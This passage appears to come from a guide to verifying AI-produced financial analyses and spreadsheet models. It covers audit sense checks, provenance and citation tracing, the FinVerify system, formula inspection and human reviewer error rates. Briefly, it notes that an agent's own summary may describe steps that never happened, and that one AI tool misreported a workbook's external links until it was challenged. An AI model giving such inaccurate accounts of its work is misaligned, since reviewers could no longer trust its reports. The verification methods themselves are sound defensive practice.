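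The expectation also has to be independent of the amount being tested. An auditor could divide the recorded $2,580,000 by $120 to get 21,500 room-nights, multiply by $120 again and find perfect agreement. In *Substantive Analytical Procedures* (2024), the PCAOB proposed to prohibit expectations that use the company's own amount or information based on it, a practice known as circular auditing. A user who asks an AI agent for a sensible range for its own forecast runs a similar risk, because the same misreading may affect both.

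Auditors don't always follow these steps. Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, said inspections had found imprecise expectations and missing thresholds, as CPA Practice Advisor reported in *PCAOB Looks to Clarify Auditing Rules on Substantive Analytical Procedures*. Without a threshold, an auditor can see a difference first and then decide that it is small enough.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) is consulting on a revised, more specific standard for analytical procedures, which its Australian counterpart summarises in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Under the proposed standard, the expectation would have to be precise enough to detect a misstatement, and the threshold could not exceed performance materiality. Auditors set performance materiality below the size of error that would matter to users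 of the statements, because several smaller errors can add up.

Breaking a total into parts usually makes the test more precise. The older PCAOB standard says that monthly figures generally work better than annual ones, and comparisons by location or line of business better than company-wide ones. Such a breakdown would catch the offsetting errors in the hotel forecast. But monthly figures can fluctuate so much that an error doesn't stand out. Law and Willett's *The Ability of Analytic Review Procedures to Signal Transaction Errors* found in computer simulations that random variation made errors harder to detect, and that some annual procedures did better than monthly ones.

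### How many errors analytical procedures find

*Auditor Detected Misstatements and the Effect of Information Technology* (Austen, Eilifsen and Messier, 2003) uses data on 58 Norwegian audits for 1997. For up to five of the largest misstatements in each audit, the auditors recorded which procedure first pointed to the problem.

| First sign of the misstatement | Share of detected misstatements |
|---|---|
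| Analytical procedures | 8% |
| Questions to the client's staff | 14% |
| Expectations from the previous year's audit | 7% |
| Detailed tests, such as checking documents, calculations and reconciliations | 62% |

Confirmations from outside parties and the observation of stock counts accounted for another 8%. The first three rows add up to 29%, compared with an equivalent share of 50% in Wright and Ashton's 1989 study of audits from the mid-1980s. Austen and colleagues suggest that auditors were relying more on detailed tests because they considered them more effective or efficient than relying on computer controls. The decline doesn't show that analytical procedures had become worse at finding errors.

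The 8% is a share of the misstatements that auditors found. Nobody knows how many they missed, so none of these figures is a detection rate. Caster, Massey and Wright point out in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* that this is a problem for the whole field, because most studies assume that detected errors are representative of all errors. The 8% could also understate what analytical procedures can do, because other procedures may have found some errors first.

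Many of the misstatements may be too small for a broad comparison to catch. The average company in the Norwegian sample had revenue of $96 million, and the auditors considered errors of about $373,000 or more to be material, meaning large enough to matter. Even a very good estimate of total revenue, accurate to within 1%, could be off by up to $960,000. To find a misstatement of $373,000, the auditor needs a more precise estimate for a smaller part of the accounts, or has to examine individual records.

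US and international standards therefore limit how far auditors may rely on plausibility. The older PCAOB standard says analytical procedures alone are unlikely to provide enough evidence where there is a significant risk of material misstatement. It also says they are poorly suited to detecting fraud, because managers can adjust the accounts to make the expected relationships hold. The international proposal keeps a similar rule, under which an auditor who doesn't test the company's controls must include detailed tests when responding to a significant risk.

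### What a sense check is good for

A sense check is still worth doing first, because it takes a few minutes and a failure is strong evidence of an error. For example, anyone who buys apples would doubt the monthly bill of more than $1,350, even without checking the formulas.

A plausibility check can also reveal that something is missing from the accounts. If a hotel leaves a week of revenue out of its ledger, every recorded payment will still match an invoice, but comparing total revenue with the number of rooms cleaned would show that the total is too low. The older PCAOB standard gives similar examples, such as estimating a shop's sales from its floor space. It also notes that comparing total salaries with the number of employees may expose unauthorised payments that individual transactions don't reveal.

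Sense checks can use knowledge that is not in the file. Suppose the hotel's manager knows that builders will close 20 rooms for 90 days next spring, but nobody told the AI agent. The forecast of $2,452,800 follows the instructions, uses the right historical data and contains no faulty formula. The manager would expect 1,800 fewer available room-nights and, at 70% occupancy and $120 a night, about $151,000 less revenue. A reviewer who has only the workbook and its sources could not find this error.

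The same reliance on experience can cause false alarms when conditions change. If a competitor next door closes, the hotel might sell 89% of its room-nights, and a range based on past years would flag a correct forecast. A manager who lowered the forecast until it looked normal would introduce an error. It would be better to check whether bookings for the coming months support the higher figure.

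## Provenance and tracing figures to their sources

The hotel's revenue forecast uses an average price of $120 a night. A sense check can show that $120 is believable, but not whether it came from last year's bookings, older bookings or a list of advertised rates. Someone has to check the original record to find out.

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people or programs did to it. Tracing means following a figure back to its original source and comparing the two. Good provenance makes tracing quicker but can't replace it, because the listed source may contain a different figure or no such figure.

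### What a provenance record contains

A provenance record for the $120 might contain:

- source: the table of completed stays in the hotel's booking system
- version: the copy that the hotel exported on 5 January
- extraction: room charges and nights for every stay in the past year
- transformations: removed 10% sales tax, then divided the charges by the number of nights
- responsibility: the AI agent that did the work, its version, and the employee who asked for it

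With this record, a second person can repeat the calculation. Suppose the table shows 20,440 nights and charges of $2,698,080 including tax. Removing the tax leaves $2,452,800, which is $120 per night. If the record left out the tax step, the second person would get $132 and wrongly conclude that the price in the forecast was incorrect.

PROV is the World Wide Web Consortium's standard model for such records. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains it with the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. The provenance record lists "entities" (a government dataset, a list of regions, the data grouped by region and the chart), "activities" (grouping the data and drawing the chart) and the "agent" responsible, an employee of a chart company. The blogger can then check each step. If the dataset is right but the grouped data is wrong, the error arose in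 the grouping. PROV treats each revision of a dataset as a new entity, so a record can also identify the version that the chart used.

The documentation for prov, a software library for writing PROV records, describes them as someone's account of what happened. Two accounts can conflict and both be valid PROV, so validity doesn't show that a record is accurate. A log that software writes automatically while an AI agent works is better evidence than a summary the agent writes afterwards, because the summary may omit a step or describe one that never happened.

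### What a digital signature adds

Content Credentials are signed records of a digital media file's provenance, based on an open standard developed by the C2PA coalition. The software that makes a file calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It puts the hash in the record and signs the record with a secret key. A reader's software can then check whether the file or its record has changed since the signing, and whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

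Checking a C2PA signature is useful if someone might have altered a bank's chart after publication. But if the bank's analyst typed a total of 240 instead of 250 before signing the chart, the signature will be valid even though the chart is wrong. C2PA states that provenance information alone cannot show whether content is true or accurate.

The record can also have gaps. Someone may remove a chart's credentials, or crop the chart with a program that doesn't update them. If a chart combines several files, its credentials can list them as "ingredients", but usually don't include the files. A reader then can't recheck an ingredient and has to rely on the result the software recorded when it added the file.

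### Citations that exist but don't support the claim

Provenance in AI-written reports usually consists of citations. A cited document may be real but not contain the figure, or it may contain the figure but not support how the report uses it.

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that analyzed when Apple's lease payments fall due. The agent calculated that 43.3% was due after more than five years, called this most of the total and inferred that the schedule eases near-term pressure on Apple's cash. Even with a correct percentage and a link to the right filing, the conclusion would fail, because the other 56.7% falls due within five years.

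In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested the citations of 14 language models by giving them research questions and having an AI judge compare their claims with the cited web pages. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported the specific facts in only 39% to 77% of cases.

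More searching made this worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. These models are no longer current. The measure is also strict because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so some failures may involve sentences the citation wasn't meant to cover. But the gap between the share of links that work and the share of claims that are supported is too large for this to explain all of it.

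Many citations support only part of a claim. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical questions, 37% of 4,649 citations to real papers supported the claim, 47% supported it partly and 16% pointed to the wrong paper. Similarly, if a financial report states that revenue "grew by 10% to $440 million", a filing that gives only the $440 million supports half of the claim.

*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, usefully judges the citation and the fact separately. If another filing confirms the 10% growth, the fact is correct, but the original citation still fails because a reader who follows it won't find the figure.

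A long list of citations is weak evidence of accuracy. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which more citations made text seem more credible, whether or not the citations supported it.

### When several sources are really one

Citations can also be second-hand. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines AI research systems in which one agent writes the report from short notes by other agents. The study's human reviewers therefore compare the report with these notes, but that isn't enough to verify a figure. If a note gives revenue as 4,955 and omits "in millions", the report can match the note and still be wrong by a factor of a million.

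Sometimes the chain of citations leads back to another AI system. Paoli (2025) reported that many articles in Grokipedia, xAI's AI-generated encyclopedia, cite Wikipedia. Content from Grokipedia has since appeared in answers from ChatGPT and Claude, according to heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*. A reader who finds the same number in Wikipedia, Grokipedia and a chatbot's answer may think that three independent sources agree, even though the number came from Wikipedia each time.

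The Verge found that Grokipedia was still a minor source for AI systems overall, in a report quoted by beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. AI systems can also end up citing AI-written text inside a company. For example, an AI-written memo might guess that a market is worth $40 million. A slide deck cites the memo, and a year later an AI agent updates the memo and cites the deck. Both documents now have a citation for the guess, although nobody measured the market.

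A checker can trace a figure by following each chain of citations back to whoever measured or recorded it, for example in an invoice, a survey or a company's own filing. Two chains that meet on the way count as one source. If a chain never reaches such a record, the figure is an assumption and should be labeled as one in the model.

### How to trace a figure

Tracing starts with a list of the model's inputs, including any numbers typed inside formulas. Checking all of them may take too long, so the next step is to rank them by their effect on the result.

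Suppose the hotel's model forecasts revenue of $2,452,800, cleaning costs of $511,000, wages of $1,200,000 and insurance of $40,000, which leaves a profit of $701,800. The checker raises each input by 10% and records how much the profit changes.

| Input | Value | Change in profit if the input is 10% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Price per night | $120 | +$245,280 |
| Occupancy | 70% | +$194,180 |
| Wages | $1,200,000 | −$120,000 |
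| Cleaning cost per night | $25 | −$51,100 |
| Insurance | $40,000 | −$4,000 |

When the hotel model's inputs are ranked by how much a 10% increase in each changes the result, price and occupancy come first. But the ranking depends on the values already in the model, so it can miss an input wrongly entered as zero. If the hotel pays rent of $300,000 and the agent entered 0, a 10% increase changes nothing and the rent ranks last. Reviewers therefore need to check zeros and blanks separately.

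The checker then opens the source of each important input and compares more than the digits. The table's examples for value, unit and restatement are invented. Guan and colleagues report the sign error, and the other examples come from *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on US company filings.

| What to compare | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Value | The source has 4,955 and the model has 4,595 |
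| Unit | A price of €120 appears as $120 |
| Scale | An agent read a JPMorgan column in dollars as thousands, so $542 became "$0.54 million" |
| Sign | An agent calculated a change of −6 in Citibank's pension expense and reported an increase of $6 million |
| Period | An agent gave Microsoft's debt due within a year as 7,832, from a first-quarter report, when the question was about the end of the fiscal year (9,227) |
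| Definition | An agent gave 4,892 as Exxon Mobil's current debt, but that was only the long-term debt due within a year; all current debt was 4,955 |
| Restatement | The model uses revenue of 400 from the original report, which the company later corrected to 385 |

The information needed for this comparison isn't always next to the number. Large US investment managers report their shareholdings on a form called 13F. Zhu and colleagues explain that values on the form were in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023 and in dollars from then on. A holding that rose from $5 million to $5.2 million would appear as 5,000 in a filing before the change and 5,200,000 in one after it. A model that didn't account for the change would show the holding growing 1,040-fold instead of by 4%.

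Amendments to the form can also cause errors. Suppose a manager's first filing lists 100,000 shares of a company and an amendment lists 30,000. If the amendment is a restatement, it replaces the earlier rows and the holding is 30,000. If it adds new holdings, the total is 130,000. The checker has to search for amendments, since the original filing won't show them, and then find out which type each one is.

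### Right number, wrong account

Zhu and colleagues also show why searching a document for a number isn't enough to verify it. They asked agents how many shares the investment group Point72 held in the games company Take-Two at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number is in the filings, but it is the holding of only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645.

A "right number, wrong account" error is a claim with the right digits but the wrong meaning. To measure how common these errors are, one study checked each claim's digits and arithmetic separately from its meaning, which covers the entity, concept, period, unit and scope (such as one firm or a whole group). The three agents tested, built on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, passed the digits and arithmetic check on 95% to 99% of claims and the meaning check on 85% to 95%. Of the claims that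 failed any check, 68% to 82% had the right digits and the wrong meaning.

Part of that share comes from the definition, which includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Without these cases, the share is still 54% to 72% of the failures. The agents also had no web access and only a basic search tool, so agents with better tools may do better. Questions about groups like Point72 were the hardest. About 91% of the claims passed the check on digits and fewer than half passed the check on meaning, although only nine groups were suitable for the test.

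### Machine-readable company filings

Some of these errors become rarer when each number is labelled with what it measures. In the XBRL format, companies attach machine-readable labels to the figures in their filings, giving the concept, company, period and unit. Amounts are in dollars rather than thousands or millions, so an AI system has no separate "in millions" note to overlook.

Farr, Johnson, Markelevich and Montecinos tested the effect in *Can AI be trusted with financial data?* They asked a language model for 26 accounting figures, such as total assets, using 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023. Lugo gives the overall error rates in *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*, and Markelevich (2025), an earlier summary of the research, gives the rates for scale errors.

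| Format of the filing | All errors | Scale errors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 18.24% | 8.16% |
| HTML (web page) | 15.75% | 5.81% |
| XBRL | 9.19% | 0.11% |

XBRL almost eliminated scale errors but reduced other errors much less. Subtracting the second column from the first leaves other errors at about 10% for text and HTML and 9% for XBRL. This is approximate because the two columns come from different stages of the research, but it suggests that a checker working from XBRL can spend less time on scale and should still check definitions and periods.

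When the model had the filing to work from, under 2% of its answers were hallucinations, according to Lugo. Most errors were misreadings of figures the company had published. The researchers also found that a newer version of Google's Gemini made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML, so newer models aren't necessarily more accurate. Current models may have quite different error rates.

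Zhu and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly broad XBRL labels can distort a comparison, and that a missing label doesn't prove that the company left the figure out.

### Tracing from the source to the output

Following every figure in an output back to its source can't reveal a figure that is missing from the output. Guan and colleagues give an example from Texas Instruments, where the question was about total current assets, meaning cash and other assets that a company expects to turn into cash or use up within about a year. An AI model answered $8,946 million, which matches the sum of four items in the filing:

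3,225 (cash) + 1,656 (short-term investments) + 1,963 (receivables) + 2,102 (prepaid and other items) = 8,946

All four figures are in the filing, and they are added correctly. But the total leaves out the company's inventory of 4,804 and should be 13,750.

To find such an omission, the checker goes through the source line by line and confirms that each line either appears in the output or has a reason to be absent. For a long source, such as a ledger of 10,000 entries, the checker can first compare the ledger's total with the model's and look for missing entries if the two differ.

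Tracing figures also can't show that a whole document is missing. An analysis meant to cover a company's four quarterly reports may use only three, and every figure can still trace to its source. The checker needs a list of the documents that should exist, ideally from the regulator's website or another source that the AI agent didn't compile. Even with that list, tracing can't find a transaction that nobody recorded, although a sense check might.

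### How many figures to check

When an output contains hundreds of figures, a checker can trace a random sample of them to their sources. If 5% of the figures are wrong, the chance that a sample of 59 contains no errors is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, so the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

For an error rate *p*, the sample size needed for a 95% chance is:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

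If 10% of the figures are wrong, 29 are enough. If 1% are wrong, the checker needs 299.

This assumes that the checker recognises every error in the sample. Someone who compares the digits but not the period or definition will miss some. If the checker notices only 80% of the errors, the effective error rate drops from 5% to 4%, and the chance of finding at least one error in 59 figures falls from 95% to 91%.

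The checker also has to choose the figures at random. Errors often cluster, for example in one badly copied table, and a checker who takes the first 59 figures may never reach that table. Letting the AI agent choose is also unwise, because it may pick the figures that are easiest to source.

A clean random sample of 59 figures is good evidence that fewer than 5% of the figures are wrong, but in an output with 400 figures, that still allows more than a dozen errors. If only one of the 400 is wrong, but by a factor of 1,000, the sample has only about a 15% chance (59 in 400) of including it. Sampling the output also can't catch a figure that is missing from it, like Texas Instruments' inventory.

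Rare but large errors need targeted checks. The checker should first trace every input near the top of the ranking, then the figures most likely to contain large errors, such as those from amended filings, periods when the unit changed or the notes to the accounts. In Markelevich's results for plain text, the error rate was 29% for figures from the notes and 17% for those from the main statements. Checking a random sample of the remaining figures can then show whether the routine work is reliable.

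### FinVerify

Guan and colleagues built a system, also called FinVerify, that automates part of this work. To decide what it should check, they examined 190 failed runs by AI agents in a public dataset of financial questions from Snorkel AI.

| Main cause of the failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 | 76.3% |
| Wrong definition, method, formula or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
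| Figures that aren't comparable, for example in different units | 8 | 4.2% |
| Wrong or unavailable period | 3 | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic, sign or accounting-identity error | 2 | 1.1% |

In one of these runs, an agent took Walmart's income from the wrong table. It reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%.

A language model assigned each run to a category in a single attempt, and no person checked the labels, so the exact shares are uncertain. They also differ sharply from those in MBABench-2.0, where misread instructions were the most common cause of wrong answers, probably because MBABench-2.0 supplies the inputs in a workbook, while the agents in Snorkel's dataset had to find their own. Recalculating the arithmetic would have exposed very few of these 190 failures, so tracing should come early in the review when an agent has gathered its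 own data.

FinVerify works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the numbers behind an answer. For each one it copies a quotation from the source and notes the period, unit and company.
2. A conventional program discards any quotation that isn't in the source or doesn't contain the number.
3. Fixed rules check publication dates, sources, comparability, arithmetic and definitions, as far as each applies.
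4. The system accepts the answer if every applicable check passes and rejects it if a check proves an error. Otherwise it gives no verdict.

The second step prevents the language model from inventing support, but the model can still copy a real quotation and record the wrong period for it.

Guan and colleagues tested FinVerify on all 357 runs in the dataset, of which 190 were wrong and 167 right. They compared it with an AI judge, a language model that reads the question, the agent's work and the answer, then gives a verdict.

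| | AI judge | FinVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 69 of 190 | 135 of 190 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 120 of 190 | 21 of 190 |
| Right answers rejected | 12 of 167 | 65 of 167 |
| No verdict | 1 of 357 | 67 of 357 |

FinVerify detected 71% of wrong answers, compared with 36% for the judge, but it also rejected 39% of correct answers, compared with 7% for the judge. Of the 90 answers that FinVerify accepted, 21 (23%) were wrong.

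The comparison favours FinVerify in two ways. FinVerify could read the tables in the company filings, which the judge could not, and its categories came from the same 190 failures it then had to detect. Both systems ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model.

FinVerify did far better on a set of 600 answers about subtotals in company accounts, where it could compare most of them with XBRL data and the company's own formulas. It rejected 94 of the 96 wrong numbers and accepted one, while rejecting 17 of 501 right answers. In the Texas Instruments case, it found all four figures in the filing and confirmed the addition, and rejected the answer only because the company's formula for current assets includes inventory.

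## Inspecting the formulas and layout of a spreadsheet model

An input can match its source and still produce a wrong result if a formula misuses it. To find such errors, someone has to read the formulas. The inspector doesn't need a known right answer but does have to understand what the workbook should calculate.

An inspector can compare a workbook with written standards. The *Financial Modelling Code* (2024), published by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, draws on seven earlier standards and advice from over a dozen organisations. In June 2026, ICAEW published a checklist for AI-built models, *How to identify AI errors in financial models*, which relies on the advice of Ian Schnoor, head of the Financial Modeling Institute, an accreditation body.

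Both documents record what experienced modellers recommend, and neither cites an experiment showing that the recommendations reduce errors. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a paper on human error in spreadsheets, argues that consensus isn't enough and that such advice needs controlled trials, as new medicines do. That seems fair, but a workbook that follows the code should at least be quicker to inspect, because it contains fewer distinct formulas.

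### Mapping the sheets

Suppose an AI agent has built a twelve-month forecast for the 80-room hotel. The inspector starts by listing the sheets, what each one contains and which other sheets it uses data from. The UK Department for Education's *Workbook, worksheets and formula design* divides sheets into four types: control (such as checks and version history), foundation (inputs), workings (calculations) and presentation (results). Numbers should flow from the inputs through the workings to the results. If a cell on the inputs sheet refers to the results, the inspector should find out why, because the figure looks like an assumption but is actually calculated.

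The map has to include hidden sheets. Excel's menu for unhiding sheets lists most of them but omits those set to "very hidden", which a user can find through Excel's programming editor. *Augmenting Financial Modelling with AI* (Schnoor, 2026) suggests 100 review questions for financial models, which cover both kinds. Hidden rows, hidden columns and white text can also conceal calculations. In FrontierFinance, one agent added 88 rows in white text.

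The inspector also looks for links to other workbooks. If the forecast reads its room price from a file on a colleague's computer, anyone else who opens the forecast may see an old price. ICAEW's checklist suggests asking the AI tool about links and hidden parts, then confirming the answer by hand. Schnoor describes a tool that gave a wrong answer about external links and acknowledged the mistake only after he pointed it out.

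It is also worth checking that Excel recalculates automatically. If someone has switched it to manual, the displayed results may belong to earlier inputs.

### Inputs and hardcoded numbers

Each input should be entered in only one place. If the price of $120 is on the inputs sheet and someone has also typed it on the summary sheet, raising the first to $130 leaves the second at $120. The code therefore calls for a single location that every formula using the input refers to. It also calls for a cell colour or border that distinguishes inputs from calculations.

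The inspector then switches on the formula view and looks for hardcoded numbers, including those inside formulas, such as the 120 in `=B3*B4*120`. Excel can select all the typed constants on a sheet at once, but this doesn't find numbers inside formulas.

Some fixed numbers in formulas are acceptable. ICAEW's code allows a 24 that converts days into hours, but not a 24 that stands for the number of staff, because staffing can change. It also recommends a labelled cell for the 3.28084 that converts metres into feet, because a reader may not recognise the number, even though it will never change. A search for numbers in formulas will therefore produce false alarms, so someone has to judge each result.

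### Comparing the formulas in a row

In a monthly forecast, the formulas in a row should normally do the same calculation for each month. According to the checklist, AI tools often change formulas partway across a forecast. This is a practitioner's impression, not based on a count, but checking the formulas for consistency takes little effort.

Suppose the hotel forecast has January in column B and December in column M. Row 3 holds the available room-nights, row 4 the occupancy and row 5 the price, and row 6 multiplies them to get revenue. The formulas for June to September are:

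| Month | Ordinary notation | R1C1 notation |
|---|---|---|
| June | `=G3*G4*G5` | `=R[-3]C*R[-2]C*R[-1]C` |
| July | `=H3*H4*H5` | `=R[-3]C*R[-2]C*R[-1]C` |
| August | `=I3*H4*I5` | `=R[-3]C*R[-2]C[-1]*R[-1]C` |
| September | `=J3*J4*J5` | `=R[-3]C*R[-2]C*R[-1]C` |

In ordinary notation, all twelve formulas look different because the column letter changes every month. R1C1 notation, which users can switch on in Excel's settings, gives each cell's position relative to the formula. `R[-3]C` means three rows up in the same column, and `C[-1]` means one column to the left. In this notation, eleven of the twelve formulas are identical, and August's differs because it uses July's occupancy.

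The error is hard to spot from the value alone. August has 80 × 31 = 2,480 room-nights. If occupancy is 80% in July and 84% in August, the correct revenue for August is 2,480 × 0.84 × $120 = $249,984, but the model shows $238,080. That is about 5% too low for the month and 0.5% too low for the year, so a reviewer doing a sense check would almost certainly miss it.

This comparison also saves a lot of reading. A forecast with 40 rows of formulas across twelve months contains 480 formulas, but perhaps only 40 different ones. Once the inspector knows that a row is consistent, they need to read only one of its twelve formulas.

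A different formula isn't necessarily wrong. The first month often needs its own formula because it starts from an opening balance. The code allows such exceptions if the modeller marks them clearly.

### Errors that repeat in every month

A row can also be consistently wrong. One common example is a total that leaves out the last row. Suppose the hotel's annual costs are in cells B2 to B5:

| Cell | Item | Amount |
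|---|---|---|
| B2 | Cleaning | $511,000 |
| B3 | Wages | $1,200,000 |
| B4 | Insurance | $40,000 |
| B5 | Marketing | $60,000 |
| B6 | Total: `=SUM(B2:B4)` | $1,751,000 |

The total should be $1,811,000. Marketing was added late and the formula's range still ends at insurance, so profit is $60,000 too high. If the same layout ran across several years, every total would have the same faulty range and the row would look consistent. To find the error, the inspector has to compare the first and last cells of the range with the block of costs. When the inspector clicks into the formula, Excel draws a coloured border around the range, which shows that marketing is outside it.

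Comparing the formulas along a row can also fail to reveal a missing anchor. When someone copies a formula to the right, Excel shifts its references to the right too, unless dollar signs anchor them. Suppose the booking website's commission rate of 15% is in cell B1, and January's commission is `=B6*B1`. The copy for February becomes `=C6*C1`, but C1 is empty, so February's commission is zero. If January's formula had been `=B6*$B$1`, the copy would still refer to the rate in B1.

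All twelve faulty formulas are identical in R1C1 notation. They should all use the same rate, but none of them contains a fixed address, which reveals the error. With January revenue of $178,560, the model calculates $26,784 in commission for the whole year instead of $367,920.

The inspector also has to check signs, because modellers differ on whether to enter costs as positive or negative numbers. If insurance is entered as −40,000 and the profit formula subtracts it, the formula adds the cost instead of deducting it, and profit is $80,000 too high. ICAEW's code recommends one sign convention for the whole workbook and a label on each row.

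To check units, the inspector can write them out next to the formula. For example, room-nights multiplied by dollars per room-night gives dollars. The code gives the example of mistakenly multiplying a price per tonne by a quantity in thousands of tonnes. At $50 a tonne and a quantity entered as 12, the model would show $600 for goods worth $600,000. Interest rates need the same check, since a monthly model that applies a 6% annual rate every month charges twelve times too much interest.

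If column B is January on the revenue sheet but December on the cost sheet, a formula that subtracts costs from revenue in column B looks correct but uses figures from different months. Under the code, each column should therefore represent the same period on every sheet that shares a timeline. An inspector can check this from the headings in about a minute.

### Circular references

A circular reference is a formula that depends on its own result. Some are accidents, such as a total that includes its own cell, but others reflect a real dependency. Schnoor's questions include the most familiar example, a model that charges interest on the average debt for the year. The interest depends on the closing debt, which depends on how much cash is left after paying interest.

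Suppose the hotel owes $1,000,000 at the start of the year and uses $300,000 of cash to pay interest and then repay debt. The interest rate is 10%. In thousands of dollars, with *I* for interest and *C* for closing debt:

- *C* = 1,000 − (300 − *I*) = 700 + *I*
- *I* = 0.10 × (1,000 + *C*) ÷ 2

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *I* = 85 + 0.05 × *I*, so the interest is 85 ÷ 0.95 = 89.47 and the closing debt is 789.47. A modeller can enter this solution as an ordinary formula. Charging interest on the opening debt is simpler and also avoids the loop, but it gives interest of 100 instead of 89.47.

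Excel normally warns about a circular reference. The iterative calculation setting suppresses the warning and repeats the calculation until the numbers settle or Excel reaches a limit. The code advises against using this setting because it can hide a second, accidental circular reference. The inspector should check whether the setting is on and, if it is, look for circular references other than the intended one.

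### What automatic formula analysis can establish

Software can do the repetitive part of this inspection. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (Cheng, 2026) describes a program that reads every cell and groups neighbouring cells that have the same type of data and, if they contain formulas, the same R1C1 formula. In the paper's example, a sales table has 909 rows of totals that multiply price by quantity. The program describes them all with one formula, their location and a few sample values.

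Cheng also describes an older technique that replaces values with their types, such as text, date or number, and works out which types each formula could receive. It would flag a formula that adds the text "abc" to a cell that may contain a number. Because it considers all the values a cell might take, it can find a formula that works today but would fail with next month's data.

A program that inspects formulas can detect when one differs from its neighbours, contains a fixed number, or adds text to a number. These are facts about the file, so the program can check every cell for them, but it can't determine what the modeller intended. Suppose the formulas for March to May correctly subtract the 20 rooms that builders will close in spring. The program would flag all three. If the modeller forgot about the closure, all twelve monthly formulas would match and the program would flag nothing.

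The same limit applies to omissions and wrong methods. Panko points out that if a company has ten major costs and the developer forgets one, the workbook may contain no trace of it. A formula that calculates the wrong thing may also look normal.

False alarms can do harm if users accept them. Panko cites an experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which students who used a grammar checker made more grammatical errors than those who didn't, because they often accepted its wrong suggestions. An inspector who "corrected" the three months with closed rooms would make the same kind of mistake.

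Cheng, whose company sells the program, built it to help language models read spreadsheets, so his evaluation doesn't measure how many errors it finds. He tested it on 50 questions with GPT-4.1, which is now old. On the 27 questions where the model needed more of the spreadsheet's contents, it requested 77% fewer cells than with the usual approach. When he ran every question three times, the usual approach failed at least once on 22 questions, and the new one succeeded all three times on 16 of these. That is encouraging, but selecting questions the usual approach had failed favours the new one, and Cheng gives no comparable result for the other 28.

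A more practical limitation is that the program groups cells down a column but not yet along a row, and financial models usually run time along the rows. It would list the hotel's twelve revenue formulas one by one in R1C1 notation instead of summarising them as a group.

### How many errors inspectors find

People miss many spreadsheet errors even when they are looking for them. In a 1999 experiment, Panko had students inspect a spreadsheet alone and then meet in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. In a 1993 study by Galletta and colleagues, individuals found 56%. Qualified accountants did slightly better than business students, but people with more spreadsheet experience did no better than people with less.

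Programmers have more data on how many errors inspectors find because they have long inspected each other's code. According to *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), results from commercial code inspections suggest that a person working alone would find only 20% to 40% of the errors. Spreadsheet inspectors may do better in experiments because the spreadsheets are small. In practice, their detection rates could well be closer to programmers' rates.

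Inspectors also tend to find fewer errors when they read faster. Panko reports a study of code inspections in which inspectors found errors in 1.6% of lines when they read 50 lines an hour, 1.2% at 150 lines an hour, and 0.6% at 200. The faster inspectors may have been reading easier code, but other studies show the same pattern. *Sarbanes-Oxley* notes that participants in the 1999 experiment were less likely to detect errors in cells with longer formulas, and recommends slowing down when inspecting those cells.

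In that experiment, students needed about 45 minutes to inspect a spreadsheet with about 20 different formulas. At that pace, the hotel forecast, which has 40, would take an hour and a half. A large model with 2,000 different formulas would take 75 hours, while the AI agents in FrontierFinance needed less than an hour on average to build a model. This helps explain why few people inspect whole workbooks. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* reports that detailed inspection was already rare when people built their own spreadsheets.

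The inspector can save time by grouping identical formulas, but reading only the complex ones is risky. Panko accepts that a complex formula is more likely to contain an error, but argues that ordinary formulas probably contain more errors in total because there are so many more of them.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

If two reviewers each find 60% of the errors, each misses 40%. If their misses are independent, both miss the same 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so together they find 84%.

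Two reviewers' misses are rarely independent, as with two quick looks at a result. Suppose a workbook has 100 errors, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of the 50 obvious ones and a 30% chance of finding each of the 50 subtle ones.

| | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors found | 45 of 50 | 49.5 of 50 |
| Subtle errors found | 15 of 50 | 25.5 of 50 |
| All errors found | 60 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

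Each reviewer still finds 60% on average, but together they find only 75%. In general, if *d* is the chance that a reviewer finds a particular error, and the reviewers differ only by luck, two of them find:

84% − the variance of *d* across the errors

Here the variance is 0.09, or nine percentage points. If both reviewers always miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing, so the total stays at 60%.

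Panko's experiment fits this account. Three independent reviewers who each detect 63% of errors would together find 1 − 0.37³, or about 95%. The real groups found 83%, less than the 86% that two independent reviewers would find.

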